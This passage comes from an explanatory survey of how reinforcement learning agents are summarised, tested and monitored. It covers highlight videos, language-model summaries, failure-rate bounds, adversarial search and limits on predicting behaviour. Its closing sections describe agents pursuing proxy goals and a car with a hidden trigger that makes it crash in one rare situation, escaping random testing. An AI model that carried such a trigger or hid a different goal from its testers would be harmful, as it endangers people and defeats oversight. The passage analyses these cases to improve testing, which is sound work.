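Other studies give mixed support for this way of choosing clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with two Pong policies, one of which had trained for much longer. After seeing states in which one action was worth far more than the others, people trusted each policy appropriately. Septon and colleagues found that HIGHLIGHTS videos helped people identify an agent's priorities more than videos of typical moments did in Pac-Man, but not in a motorway driving task, perhaps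 because the motorway allows fewer kinds of behaviour.

HIGHLIGHTS also depends on the agent's own estimates, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Suppose a car has never learned that ice lengthens its stopping distance. On an icy road, it gives braking early and driving on almost the same value, so the summary is likely to leave out the scene in which it will crash. Random clips don't depend on the agent's estimates and show how often things happen, but five of them would probably leave out the icy road too.

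Summaries can also make very different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act similarly in the most important states even if one is far better overall, and proposes showing situations where they would act differently.

To make a similar-situation video, the system takes a scene that the user wants to understand, finds a similar one in the agent's training records, and plays what the agent did next. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people identified the agent's goal 53.0% of the time with these videos, more often than with forecasts of its rewards. In principle the method doesn't need Q-values, and an auditor without training records could use recordings of tests. But two similar-looking scenes can differ in a detail that changes the agent's choice, such as a car in the oncoming lane. A clip from early in training may also show a habit that the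 agent has since lost.

All these clips show situations the agent has already encountered. Saulières describes a 2022 method that uses a separate, exploratory policy to reach states that did not occur in training, then shows what the agent does from there.

### Putting behaviour into words

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour. A program describes in words what the agent observed and did over 50 episodes, and GPT-4 Turbo looks for patterns in this log. The log includes the rewards the agent earned but not its Q-values. According to its summary, one agent that could see only nearby squares kept going until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the wall on its right.

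Six reinforcement learning researchers watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the researchers' points, and the researchers agreed with 82% of the language model's points. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding the agent. But when people had to match a summary to one of three agents, there was no significant difference between text and video.

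A written summary of an agent's behaviour can be false, unlike a plain recording. One summary described an agent as frequently checking for walls, and none of the researchers who assessed it agreed. Some participants also praised the summaries for explaining why an agent acted as it did, but the language model that wrote them had only a log of behaviour, so any reasons in them were guesses.

### Counting failures

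Clips help people form an impression of an agent, but estimating how often it fails requires many trials. If a car fails on a fraction p of its journeys, the chance of n independent journeys without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p at the 95% level, testers need enough journeys to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Therefore, if there are no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n:

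| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row shows why 50 perfect games of Pong didn't prove that VIPER's tree was safe. A tree that lost one game in 20 would still have had about an 8% chance of winning all 50.

The bound means that a car with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the car's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the car fails once in the n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so it would take about 47,000 journeys to reach the same standard. If the developer then retrains the car to fix the fault, the old journeys do not count as tests of the new policy.

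At 20 minutes each, 30,000 journeys take 10,000 hours. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day could complete them in ten days. The same cars would need about 27 years to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. Testing in a simulator is much faster, but the failure rate there may differ from the rate on real roads.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the journeys the car will make. Suppose a simulator runs 100 traffic scenarios 300 times each. If neither the traffic nor the policy involves chance, every repeat will be identical, so the testers will have 100 trials instead of 30,000, and an upper bound of 3%.

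### Looking for rare failures

Testers need fewer trials if they know where failures are likely. Suppose the car can fail only at a red light with an empty oncoming lane, and 1% of journeys include such a junction. If the car passes 300 of these journeys without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1 in 100. Across all journeys, the bound is 1% of that, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 300 trials instead of 30,000, but the result is wrong if the car can also fail elsewhere.

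A program can search for dangerous situations. It starts with an ordinary scene, changes something such as the speed of another car, and runs the agent again. It then keeps the changes that bring the agent closer to failure, for instance by reducing the smallest distance between the cars. This can find rare failures much faster than random trials. However, the share of these runs that end in failure is not the failure rate on the road, because the program looks for hard cases. For the same reason, the 3/n rule does not apply if the program finds no failures.

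A search, like a proof about a decision tree, covers only what somebody has defined as a failure, so it could miss the car that drives around the stop line. An explanation based on rewards doesn't give a failure rate, but it can help here by showing the zero for red-light penalties in the oncoming lane. That would give a designer a reason to test that lane and to count passing the light there as a failure.

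Explaining an agent by its expected rewards is less useful when the agent doesn't recognise the danger. For example, a car driving on ice may expect to arrive safely, so its expected rewards give no warning. A program that tests the car on different road surfaces could still find the crash.

### Monitoring an agent in use

Testing can continue after people start using the agent. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 journeys a day, and roadworks raise its failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The operators can then expect one failure a day instead of one every ten days, and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three days. A single failure in three days wouldn't show that anything had changed, since the chance of at least one was already 26% at the old rate. Three failures in three days would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of three or more at the old rate is about 0.4%.

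This is acceptable if a failure causes a late arrival, but not if it causes a death. Operators can detect a problem sooner by counting near misses, which are more common than crashes, or by checking whether the agent is meeting situations unlike those in its tests. Forecasts of reward may also give earlier warning. CrystalBox, for instance, predicted most long stalls in a video before they happened, while a record of behaviour would show a stall only after it had begun. The forecasts also need monitoring, because CrystalBox learned to make them from particular network conditions.

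### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an agent's behaviour in one environment can reveal about its choices in another. They imagine an observer who knows how often each outcome follows each decision in the first environment, and they assume that:

- The agent behaves as if it has a model of what causes what.
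- This model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the first environment. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*.
- The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will give the best result on average, and the observer can measure that result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model may still be wrong about situations outside the first environment. Many models can therefore fit the same record, and the observer can rule out a decision only if every one of those models predicts that some other decision would be better.

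In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system can't tell which type it is treating. Each patient also has a blood pressure reading of 0 or 1:

| Patient type | Blood pressure reading | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
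| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Treatment B works for 60% of patients and treatment A for 40%, so the system chooses B. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that sets their reading to 1. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

The record covers the 40% of patients whose reading was already 1. B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across all patients. Nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% when their reading is 1. The system's model might predict that only A would work for them, or that only B would. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere between these limits:

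- lowest: 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4
- highest: 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Since the advantage could be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the record perfectly but lead to opposite choices. With the second drug, one model predicts that B would work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, while the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A.

The prediction gets easier as the new situation becomes more common in the record. If B still worked for everyone with a reading of 1 and A for half of them, the observer could rule out A once more than two-thirds of patients had that reading naturally. B's known advantage over A would then be more than one-third, and the unseen patients could reduce it by less than one-third.

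Bellot and colleagues also relaxed the assumptions. In the table below, the observer could rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible advantage of the other treatment were above zero. A value of −1 means that the record gives no information.

| Situation | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's model is only approximately correct | −0.55 | −0.88 |
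| The system pursues a proxy that is at least 90% likely to count a good result as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| In a new population, 90% of patients have a reading of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something that affects blood pressure changes, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The limits in the fourth row are cautious, so the system may be more predictable than they indicate. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range, and so can knowing more about the causal relationships involved.

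A reward explanation would not distinguish the two models in the original example, because both have the same goal. Under the original conditions, both also give B a value of 0.6 and A a value of 0.4. They differ in what they predict about the second drug. If testers can simulate patients who take that drug, they can see which treatment the system chooses. The limits matter most when nobody can run such a test.

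Knowing the goal is more useful when the system may be pursuing a proxy. Without any known link between the proxy and the measured result, both limits would fall to −1. An accurate account of the goal could bring them back to −0.4 and −0.8, though it still wouldn't show which treatment the system would choose. A reward inferred from the same record may not be accurate.

Real agents may be even harder to predict, because a neural network may not act on any consistent model of its environment. To check for fairness, an auditor can compare how an agent treats different groups, as Krishnan's argument suggests. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that an auditor can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent's model predicts that a patient would have had the same result if they had belonged to another group.

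### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Two agents that act alike in every test get the same score, even if they pursue different goals. In CoinRun, if an agent had succeeded on a million levels with the coin at the far right, testers could have put an upper bound of 3 in a million on its failure rate for levels of that kind, but they would have had no evidence about levels with the coin elsewhere.

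Neither the training reward nor a reward inferred from those levels would have done better. The agent's value estimates could have exposed the problem only in a scene that separated the coin from the end of the level, and anyone with such a scene could also have let the agent play it. The reward function was still useful for designing the test, because a tester who knows the reward is for the coin can ask what else was always next to it in training.

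Hidden triggers are harder to find. Suppose a car tries to hit another car in one particular situation, which occurs on one journey in 100,000, and otherwise drives normally. It would have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 random journeys without a failure. The testers' upper bound of 1 in 10,000 would be correct, but it would offer little protection against someone who knew the trigger and could create it on purpose. Reward bars from those journeys might miss the trigger too, but a search that happened to create the right situation could reveal it.

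A test can reveal a fault without revealing its cause. In the study with the robot arm, people who watched the robot could tell that something was wrong but often picked the wrong feature as the cause. A regulator could reject the robot on that evidence, but a developer trying to repair it would still need to find out what it had failed to learn.
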